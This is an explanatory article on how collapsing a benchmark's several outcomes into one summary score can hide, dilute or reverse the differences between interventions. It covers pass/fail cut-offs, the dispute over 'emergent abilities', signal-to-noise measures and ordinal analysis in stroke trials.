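# How a benchmark's single summary score can hide differences between interventions

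## What a single score keeps and what it discards

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that people use to compare things. In artificial intelligence (AI), the things are usually models, and the tests are questions or tasks. Often people use a benchmark to measure the effect of changing a model, such as by using a new training method, a different prompt or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Other fields make similar comparisons under other names. Clinical trials compare treatments, and economists compare rules a government might adopt. Any such change is called an *intervention*.

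Most benchmarks take more than one measurement. A test of a safety filter might record how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, how accurate its remaining answers are and what they cost. An intervention's *outcome profile* is the full list of its measurements before anyone combines them. The *summary score* is the single number computed from that profile, and it usually appears in the headline or on the leaderboard (a public ranking of entries).

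### From many numbers to one

A summary score is a function that takes several numbers and returns one. The most common is the weighted average, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the outcomes and the w's are positive weights that sum to 1. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) sets up benchmarks this way. Each model has a number between 0 and 1 for each criterion, which is the average result it would get over the whole population of possible test cases. The weights combine these numbers into one score, and changing the weights can change the order of the models.

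A weighted average can give many different profiles the same score. With two equally weighted outcomes, every profile whose outcomes sum to 160 scores 80, including (80, 80), (90, 70) and (100, 60). Someone who sees only the 80 cannot tell which of these profiles the intervention has. If one intervention is at least as good as another on every outcome and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other, and it will have the higher average under any positive weights. But an intervention with a higher average does not necessarily dominate the other.

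Each entry in a profile is itself a summary, so some information is lost before the entries are combined into a single score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, describes NESSiE, a benchmark that pairs two tasks. In one, the model must withhold forbidden information, and in the other it must provide information that the user may have. Suppose a model gets each task right in 80% of pairs. Those two rates show only that it gets both tasks right in somewhere between 60% and 80% of pairs. NESSiE therefore scores each pair jointly, so a model that refuses everything gets no credit.

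### Three ways an effect disappears

An average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of two measures, and a new training method raises one to 90 and lowers the other to 70. The average stays at 80, so anyone who reads only the averages will conclude that the method did nothing, even though each score changed by 10 points. This need not be rare. A stricter safety filter, for example, tends to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, and an intervention that trades one outcome for another leaves the average roughly unchanged. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) keeps eight dimensions separate because a single aggregate could hide that a model combines strong performance with weaker safety.

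Averaging can dilute a change in one outcome even when no other outcome moves in the opposite direction. If an intervention adds 10 points to one of 20 equally weighted outcomes and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the average rises by 10/20, or 0.5 points. In general, a change in one outcome moves the average by that change times the outcome's weight. So a benchmark can become less sensitive to a particular intervention as its makers add more outcomes to make it comprehensive.

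An effect can also fall below the *metric resolution*, the smallest real difference between two interventions that a metric can show reliably. The score on a 50-question pass/fail test moves in steps of 2 points, and an intervention that improves many answers without turning any fail into a pass doesn't change the score. Graded scoring, which gives partial credit, captures some of these improvements. The eight-dimension framework converts every result to a band from 0 to 4, which hides differences between systems in the same band. A longer test doesn't solve the problem by itself. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in writing 1,000 questions. Questions of roughly equal difficulty make the test sensitive to small differences between models near that level but barely sensitive elsewhere, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broad range but leave few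 at each level, which makes the results noisy.

Averaging and rounding can also combine to hide a change. If averaging shrinks a 10-point gain on one part of a benchmark to 0.5 points, the overall score might rise from 79.6 to 80.1, which a table of whole numbers would show as 80 both times.

### Hidden, reversed or lost in noise

The choice of summary rule can also reverse the order of two interventions. Suppose intervention A scores 90 on the first outcome and 60 on the second, while B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 72.5. With double weight on the second outcome, B leads by 73.3 to 70. This is a *rank reversal*, a change of order that comes from the summary rule alone. More data can't settle which order is right, because that depends on how much the second outcome matters.

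*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that, for any positive weights on two or more outcomes, a system that fails completely on a critical outcome can still rank above one that does moderately well on everything. For example, with four equally weighted outcomes, system A scores 0.75 overall if it gets 0 on the critical outcome and 1 on the other three. It therefore ranks above system B, which gets 0.7 on all four. The problem is smaller when the critical outcome has more weight. At a weight of 0.9, A scores only 0.1 overall, so it outranks B only if B scores below 0.1 throughout. The paper concludes that a composite score may rank systems that have already passed the critical requirement, but should not decide whether they pass.

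Sampling noise is a separate problem that people easily confuse with the other two. A different sample of test questions would give a somewhat different result. For a model with a true success rate of 80%, a test of 100 questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 4 points. Adding questions shrinks that error but doesn't prevent cancellation. Even after a million questions, (80, 80) and (90, 70) both average 80.

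Dilution makes an effect harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose each of 20 outcomes is measured with 100 independent pass/fail questions, and an intervention raises the score on one outcome from 80% to 90% while the rest stay at 80%. On that outcome, the gain is 10 points with a standard error of 5, which most researchers would take seriously. In the average, the gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 1.3, which chance could easily explain. The benchmark would need about 25 times as many questions to show the effect as clearly in the average.

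Readers often can't tell whether two equal scores reflect a real tie or noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among empirical reports on systems that route each request to one of several AI components, 75% omit repeated runs or a measure of their variance, according to *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026).

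### The criticism of aggregates in AI

The recent discussion in AI starts largely from a short policy article in *Science*. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) grant that aggregate metrics show performance at a glance and allow simple comparisons, but argue that they make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

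The example also shows that an aggregate score depends on who is in the test set. The same program would be 82% accurate on a test set split equally between those two groups, and 96% accurate if darker-skinned women made up one in ten of the faces.

Burnell and colleagues raise a related objection to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with a leaderboard that averages them. A plain average gives a task on understanding sports the same weight as one on causal reasoning, and people who average tasks rarely explain why the weights should be equal. Aggregates can also mislead when AI systems are compared with humans. One AI system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found.

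They propose breaking results down by features that affect performance, explaining every decision to aggregate, and releasing the result for each test case. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They acknowledge that somebody has to label the cases, and that the more subgroups an analyst examines, the more likely it is that one of them looks striking by chance.

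### How common the single metric is

The best count of metrics per benchmark dates from mid-2020. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,867 papers from Papers with Code, a public repository of machine-learning results. The repository held one performance metric for 77.2% of the 2,298 benchmark datasets and two for another 14.4%. If variants of the same metric count separately, the 77.2% falls to 70.4%. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of datasets, usually on its own. It is a poor metric to use alone, because if 95% of cases belong to one class, a program that always names that class is 95% accurate. The figures cover only what annotators entered into the repository, so they omit any metric that a paper reported but nobody entered.

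Not all papers rely on a single metric. A later survey, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024), found 634 uses of automatic metrics, under 283 different names, in about a hundred papers from 2023 on text generation, or roughly six uses per paper. But the papers gave no reason for the choice in 76.9% of those uses, and several unexplained metrics are hardly easier to judge than one.

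Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.7% scored answers only by exact match with a reference answer, and 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite of several abilities. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that most public leaderboards for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, still rank by a single outcome score.

Sometimes the profile itself omits outcomes because nobody measured them, and no formula for combining scores can restore them. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of 84 papers on agents reported technical metrics, but only 15% reported both technical metrics and human-centred ones, such as trust or usability. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi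 and colleagues (2026) found that 143 of 247 studies measured accuracy, two measured privacy protection and none measured security.

### The case for one number

A single score is still useful to someone who must choose one filter to install or one treatment to fund, because they need a ranking, and a profile of separate scores often doesn't provide one. For example, if one intervention scores 90 and 70 on two outcomes and another scores 80 on both, each is better on one outcome. If ten outcomes were unrelated and ties were impossible, one of two interventions would score higher on all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons, on average.

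Real outcomes tend to move together, which makes a single score more informative. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 AI benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and built an index on that basis. The index combines around 40 benchmarks into one capability number for each of around 200 models. Epoch AI calls its underlying assumption "over-simplified" but defends it because it requires few resources and produces plausible rankings. This defence is weaker for interventions, because rankings will be more consistent across tests for models of very different strength than for two versions of one model that differ only in a trade-off.

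Agreeing on a single score in advance also makes it hard for a company to pick the tests that suit its model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

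The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that false conclusions become more likely as a trial analyses more outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A single score brings that chance back to 5%, but only if the researchers choose the formula before they see the results.

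Allouah and Duchi add a newer argument. Developers consult the same benchmark for years and adjust their models to the results, so they may fit the quirks of its particular questions. A benchmark that publishes only new records on one score reveals little about those quirks, but if it allows many weightings, many more submissions can be the best at something, and each one reveals a bit more. For a fixed number of outcomes, the test set size needed to keep the best scores accurate over *k* submissions grows like log *k*. Once the number of outcomes is a large enough multiple of log *k*, the required size grows like √*k*. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000, though the actual sizes also depend on constant factors.

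They then attacked four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models, and used the feedback to combine them by majority vote. When the feedback showed every profile that no earlier submission dominated, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials. When it showed only new records on one aggregate score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between benchmarks. Showing only the single score cut the rate from 99.2% to 0.8% on HELM Lite, but only from 88.4% to 76.0% on LiveBench. The attacks were deliberate, and how often the same problem arises in ordinary development is unknown.

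The remaining argument for a single score is that readers who see a profile will either weigh it anyway, each with private weights, or fall back on some cruder number. That worry led to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, literacy and purchasing power into one figure per country. The economist Amartya Sen opposed the idea, and his colleague Mahbub ul Haq answered that they needed a measure as vulgar as gross national product, "just one number", but less blind to social life. According to Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005), worldwide press coverage won Sen over. ITUC's *25 years of human development* makes the more general point that people given only a broad set of measures go back to income per head.

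Statisticians at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use composite indexes (scores built by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators) because they are easier to interpret than many separate indicators. They add that users easily and often misread these indexes because they cannot see how the scores are calculated. All this supports computing a score, but gives little reason to publish it without the profile.

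People who build a score first decide how finely to measure each outcome, then check that all the outcomes share a scale and a direction, such as higher being better. Next, they set the weights and decide how far a good result can offset a bad one. They then choose how to average over test cases and how to turn the scores into a ranking. Once they have a ranking, they can test whether it holds under other reasonable choices and decide how much of the outcome profile to publish beside it.

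## Scoring each outcome finely enough to show an effect

People have to score each outcome before combining it with others, and the simplest score is pass or fail. Most pass-or-fail scores are based on a graded quantity. An examiner judges an essay's quality and passes it if it reaches a set mark. A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability, and its answer counts as right only if the correct option has the highest probability. Statisticians call converting a graded quantity to a yes or no *dichotomization*. It discards all differences between cases on the same side of the cut-off.

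### What a cut-off costs

Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an intervention raises every case by 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher compares a group of cases that get the intervention with an equal group that don't. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the intervention does nothing, and wants an 80% chance (80% *power*) of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of cases each group needs is roughly

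n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' expected scores, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single score in each group, and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. If the researcher records the outcome in full, each variance is 1 and d is 0.2, so n is 7.85 × 2 / 0.04, or about 390. The same formula gives the cost of different cut-offs:

| How the researcher scores the outcome | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Cases per group |
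|---|---|---|---|
| In full | mean 0 | mean 0.2 | 390 |
| Cut at the median of both groups together | 46.0% pass | 54.0% pass | 615 |
| Cut 1 standard deviation above the untreated mean | 15.9% pass | 21.2% pass | 830 |
| Cut 2 standard deviations above it | 2.3% pass | 3.6% pass | 2,570 |
| Cut 2 standard deviations below it | 97.7% pass | 98.6% pass | 3,600 |

The intervention has the same effect in every row. With 400 cases per group, a researcher who records full scores has about an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who records only whether each score is more than two standard deviations above the mean has about a 20% chance, and will probably report no significant difference.

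When an effect is small, a median split of 1,000 cases carries as much information as full scores for about 640. If the shift is δ standard deviations, full scores differ between the groups by δ and have a variance of 1, so the squared difference per unit of variance is δ². With a median split, the shift changes the result only for cases that were just below the cut-off. Their share of all cases is δ times the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 1/√(2π). A score with a 50% pass rate has a variance of 1/4, so the squared difference per unit of variance is δ²/(2π) ÷ (1/4), or (2/π)δ², which is about 0.64δ². A cut-off further from the centre loses more information because fewer cases lie just below it. With a cut-off two standard deviations out, 1,000 cases carry only as much information as full scores for about 130.

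### All-or-nothing scores on long tasks

The problem is worse for tasks with many steps. Suppose an AI agent must get 20 steps right to complete a task, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The agent then completes a fraction p²⁰ of its tasks. An intervention that raises p from 0.90 to 0.95 raises task success from 0.12 to 0.36. One that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, a larger gain per step, raises task success from about 0.000001 to 0.00004. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, the agent would almost certainly score zero both before and after this second intervention.

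A 5-point rise in per-step success is easier to detect than the resulting jump in whole-task success from 0.12 to 0.36, although it is smaller, because whole-task results vary much more from one task to the next. By the formula above, a researcher needs about 22 tasks per group when recording how many steps succeed, and 47 when recording only whether each task was completed. For a rise in per-step success from 0.5 to 0.6, the figures are about 20 and more than 200,000.

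Steps are seldom independent, and an agent may notice and fix its own mistakes, so success rates on long tasks can fall more slowly than p²⁰. But any score that requires everything to go right will distort the scale in this way, including one that counts only the games in which players reach the best possible joint outcome.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

This bend is central to a dispute about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In an example from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of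 three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

The p²⁰ reasoning makes the rise in those figures look less sudden. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, accuracy per digit is the cube root of accuracy per answer, which gives 22%, 43% and 93%. Whole-answer accuracy rose by 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 19 points per doubling between the last two, while accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13. The assumptions are rough, since some sums have four digits, but under them the improvement no longer accelerates with model size.

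Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument in general form and tested it. They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, and scored them in two ways. Under exact match, ability on the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. Under *token edit distance*, the number of tokens (chunks of text) that must be changed to make an answer correct, it improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions to measure very low success rates, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

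They then looked at BIG-bench, the collection of language tasks that Burnell and colleagues criticised for its plain average. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. Finally, they produced the effect on purpose in small image-recognition networks. The networks improved steadily, but they seemed to gain an ability all at once when the score required several images in a row to be right. They conclude that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, but explicitly do not rule out real ones.

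Berti and colleagues find the case weaker than it looks. Some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. The test for emergence on BIG-bench was also strict, because it required the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. Four successively larger models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. Wei and colleagues had also already found jumps under partial-credit metrics on a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

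Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same body of text. They compared the models by pre-training loss rather than size. This loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and it falls as a model learns. On eight of 12 datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then started to improve.

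To see whether the metric caused this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. So the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but had not yet learned to pick the right ones.

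These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a rise can look steep, while Du and colleagues show that performance on some tasks doesn't rise at all until a certain point. After that point, it improved gradually in their data. They didn't repeat the check with a continuous metric on the word problems, so the evidence for a threshold there still comes only from exact-match scoring.

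Random variation between training runs can explain some jumps that neither paper covers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. Researchers usually train one model per size, so their curve jumps when one model fails and the next larger one succeeds.

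The researchers found the same split in 80 partly reset copies of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some copies stayed near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. An average over seeds can therefore be far from the score of any individual model. If half the runs score 0% and half score 30%, the mean is 15%, and an intervention that raises it to 20% may have changed only how often training succeeds.

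Smooth curves can also mislead. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a model goes through many abrupt improvements in training, most of which disappear when researchers average the loss over all examples. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), overall loss fell smoothly while different points of grammar improved at different times. For most of them, accuracy rose over the same stretch of training as the log-probability gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But pooling models with different training would blur any jumps that happen at different sizes, which weakens this evidence.

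Theorists disagree about whether emergence is a product of the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and no change of metric could remove that threshold. But the task is artificial, so it doesn't show that a similar limit caused any particular jump on a benchmark. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) attributes emergence to thresholds in the metric. It states that a jump in a continuous score would count against this view if the jump remained after researchers removed all rounding and cut-offs.

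The dispute has narrowed since 2023. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside the models themselves. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. Benchmark builders don't need to settle this first, because the same set of answers can look flat, sudden or gradual depending on the scoring method. A flat pass rate is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has no effect on small models.

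### Floor and ceiling effects

A *floor effect* occurs when nearly all results sit at the bottom of the scale, and a *ceiling effect* when nearly all sit at the top. Either one hides differences between interventions. The floor can be above zero, as on a test with four options per question, where guessing scores about 25%. The last row of the table above shows a ceiling effect, with 97.7% of cases passing without any help. There, a researcher needs 3,600 cases per group to detect an effect using pass/fail results, but only 390 using full scores.

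Ceilings mainly hide improvements and floors mainly hide declines, because a score near either limit has little room to move closer to it. Suppose a developer tests whether a safety filter harms a model's ability in advanced mathematics, using a set of problems of which the model solves only 1%. Even if the filter destroyed that ability, the score would fall by only one percentage point, and the developer might conclude that the filter does no harm.

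One remedy is to choose questions of suitable difficulty. Test designers do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is. Another is to give partial credit. A third is to keep the pass mark but allow many more attempts, so that a success rate of one in 10,000 becomes measurable. A method called PassUntil takes this approach, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that it makes a model's chance of solving each problem predictable from smaller models. But repeated attempts take a lot of compute, and they help only if the model's answers vary between attempts.

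### The signal-to-noise ratio

A wide spread of scores is useful only if it is large compared with the random variation in each score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this idea into a measure that developers can calculate for any benchmark. They take a set of models trained with similar amounts of computing power and define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

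For noise, they use the last few checkpoints of a training run, which are copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds:

noise = standard deviation of the checkpoints' scores / their mean

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the spread of scores across models (signal) divided by the variation in a typical model's score from one checkpoint to the next (noise). If models score between 40% and 50% and the standard deviation between checkpoints is 1 point, the ratio is about 10. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the ratio is about 2, and which of two models scores higher may depend on when their training stopped. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of training, so a one-point gain would be weak evidence that an intervention helped.

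Dividing by the mean lets developers compare benchmarks that use different units. But the signal depends on only two models, so one unusually bad model can inflate it. It also measures the spread across a whole set of models. Someone testing a single intervention needs to compare that intervention's likely effect with the noise, and this ratio may be much lower.

### Small experiments and large decisions

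Heineman and colleagues tested their ratio on the problem of choosing between collections of training text. Developers can't afford to train a large model on each collection, so they train small models and pick the collection that does best. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how well this works by training 1,050 models, with 14 sizes and three random seeds for each of 25 collections. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Eight methods that fitted a trend across several sizes did no better for the same amount of computing.

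The computing power needed for useful rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less computing power than the large models needed. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, gave no useful information until the models reached a certain size, after which its rankings improved steadily. This floor effect affected the decision itself, because the small models' HellaSwag scores didn't show differences that would matter later.

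Continuous scores removed much of the problem. Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability they gave to correct answers instead of by accuracy. This made several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and two sets of programming problems, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large model's computing power.

Heineman and colleagues found that a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct decisions, while signal alone and noise alone had little relation to it. They then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with *bits-per-byte*. This is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, and it measures how much the correct answer surprises the model. The change improved decisions on 90.0% of 30 benchmarks. On 73.3% of them, it also lowered the error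 of scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to small models' results and extend to predict a large model's. The results varied widely, as this selection shows (each cell gives the figure for the usual score, then for bits-per-byte):

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct decisions | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
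| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

The largest gains came on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a fully correct answer, so their accuracy stays near zero. On SQuAD and Jeopardy, the signal-to-noise ratio rose slightly but predictions became much worse, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better predictions.

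The paper's definition uses the same score to rank both the small models and the large ones, so part of the improvement in the headline figures may only show that small models' bits-per-byte predicts large models' bits-per-byte. Magnusson and colleagues ran a harder test on their ten multiple-choice tasks by using the small models' probabilities to predict which large models would be more accurate. Continuous scores helped there too, which is better evidence that they measure something developers want to know.

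More questions don't always raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full test, and that using only their scores to pick the better training text worked slightly more often. Some of the other subjects may have had bad questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But dropping noisy subjects also changes what the test covers, and a developer who cares about one of those subjects would need better questions for it.

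A score can be continuous and still be uninformative. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation of accuracy step by step, starting with the log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they converted it into the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options, the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score left that proportion almost unchanged, and accuracy lowered it further. Much of the loss therefore occurred before any cut-off, when the score began to depend on the wrong options as well as the right one.

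Magnusson and colleagues found a similar pattern. On five of their tasks, the most useful scores for small models were the raw probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. The total can't measure whether a model knows the answer, because it counts every option equally. It may reflect how familiar the model is with the kind of text in the test. It is therefore reasonable to use the total to choose training data early on, but misleading to report it as a measure of what a finished model can do.

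### Stroke trials and the full disability scale

Medical researchers debated how finely to score outcomes before AI researchers did. Most trials of stroke treatments measure recovery with the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (dead), but researchers have usually split the scale in two. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* (Murray, Sandset and colleagues, 2011) describes the conventional split as between patients who are independent and those who are "dead or dependent". If a trial counts scores of 0 to 2 as a good outcome, it doesn't register any benefit when a treatment moves a patient from 5 to 3.

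*Ordinal* analysis uses the order of all seven levels. The usual method, ordinal logistic regression, assumes that a treatment multiplies the odds of a better outcome by the same factor at every cut-off, and estimates that factor from all the cut-offs at once. For small effects, the information per patient is then proportional to (1 − Σpᵢ³)/3, where pᵢ is the share of patients at level i. With a single cut-off, it is p(1 − p), where p is the share with a good outcome. If patients are spread evenly over the seven levels, the full scale gives 16/49, a cut-off after level 2 gives 12/49 and a cut-off after level 1 gives 10/49. Compared with using the full scale, the trial would need a third more patients with the cut-off after level 2 and 60% more with the cut-off after level 1.

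Real data support using the full scale. In 2007, the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials collaboration reanalysed earlier trials and found that methods that kept the order of the levels were the most efficient. The finer distinctions also matter to patients. In *Ordinal vs dichotomous analyses of modified Rankin Scale*, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2018) followed 1,607 stroke patients and found that the full scale at three months was more strongly related to death within five years than either of the two common cut-offs, with similar results for later disability and the cost of care. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, which studies brain injuries, predicts that its results will carry over to other fields, especially where patients' outcomes cover the whole scale.

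Many stroke trials still used cut-offs after the reanalysis. Nunn, Bath and Gray (2016), in *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials*, reviewed 42 trials published between 2007 and 2014. Twenty-five used a cut-off and eight used an ordinal method. Ten trials counted only scores of 0 and 1 as a good outcome, and another ten counted scores up to 2, so two trials with identical patient scores could have reported different success rates. Nunn and colleagues suggest that researchers may have kept cut-offs because the US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to accept anything else, and because doctors find ordinal results hard to interpret.

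Their figures also show the limits of a better scale. Two of the eight ordinal trials found a statistically significant effect, almost the same rate as in the other trials (nine of 34). This comparison is weak because the trials tested different treatments, but even a more sensitive analysis can't find a benefit in a treatment that has none.

The ordinal method can also hide harm when its main assumption fails. Nunn and colleagues give the example of thrombolysis, which dissolves blood clots. It raises the odds of a good recovery but, in some circumstances, may also raise the odds of death. Suppose that of 100 untreated patients, 30 recover well, 50 are left disabled and 20 die, while of 100 treated patients, 40 recover well, 32 are left disabled and 28 die. The full table of outcomes shows 10 more good recoveries and 8 more deaths. A single odds factor for every cut-off would blend the benefit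 with the harm, and using only a cut-off at good recovery would be even worse, because it would leave out the extra deaths entirely.

A further objection is that ordinal analysis treats every step on the scale as equally important. In *Weights for ordinal analyses of the modified Rankin Scale in stroke trials*, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2020) suggest this may be one reason the method is still rare, and propose giving more weight to the steps that matter most. They base the weights on patients' outcomes over the next five years, including death, dementia and the cost of care.

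### When a cut-off is the better choice

For some tasks, only full success is useful. A password either opens the account or doesn't, and a program that corrupts one customer record in ten may be no more usable than one that corrupts two in ten. Partial credit in such cases gives credit for progress that doesn't help the user, and it can rank a system that always comes close but never succeeds above one that often succeeds. The pass rate is then the right outcome to report, even if measuring it takes more cases.

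A finer scale can also add noise. Suppose human judges rate essays on a 100-point scale, and their ratings differ from the essays' true quality by a random error. In the 0.2 shift example, the number of essays needed per group rises from 390 to 390 × (1 + e), where e is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true quality. Once e exceeds 0.57, the researcher needs more than the 615 essays per group that an error-free pass-or-fail test at the median would require. Few such tests exist for essays, but they are common for computer programs, which either pass a set of checks or fail. Splitting the judges' ratings into pass and fail wouldn't help, because the error would still be there.

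The 2/π rule applies when outcomes follow a bell curve. Costs and response times often include a few extreme values, which make averages unstable. With the Laplace distribution, for example, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, a median split needs only half as many cases as a comparison of averages.

A finer scale may also measure the wrong thing precisely. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. If each digit is a token, token edit distance counts one error for the answer 2724, which is wrong by 7,000, and also one error for 9723, which is wrong by 1. The metric improves smoothly as models grow, but it measures how much an answer looks like the right one. A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't rule out this problem. If models differ consistently in answer length, a score that only counts words will have an excellent ratio on any benchmark.

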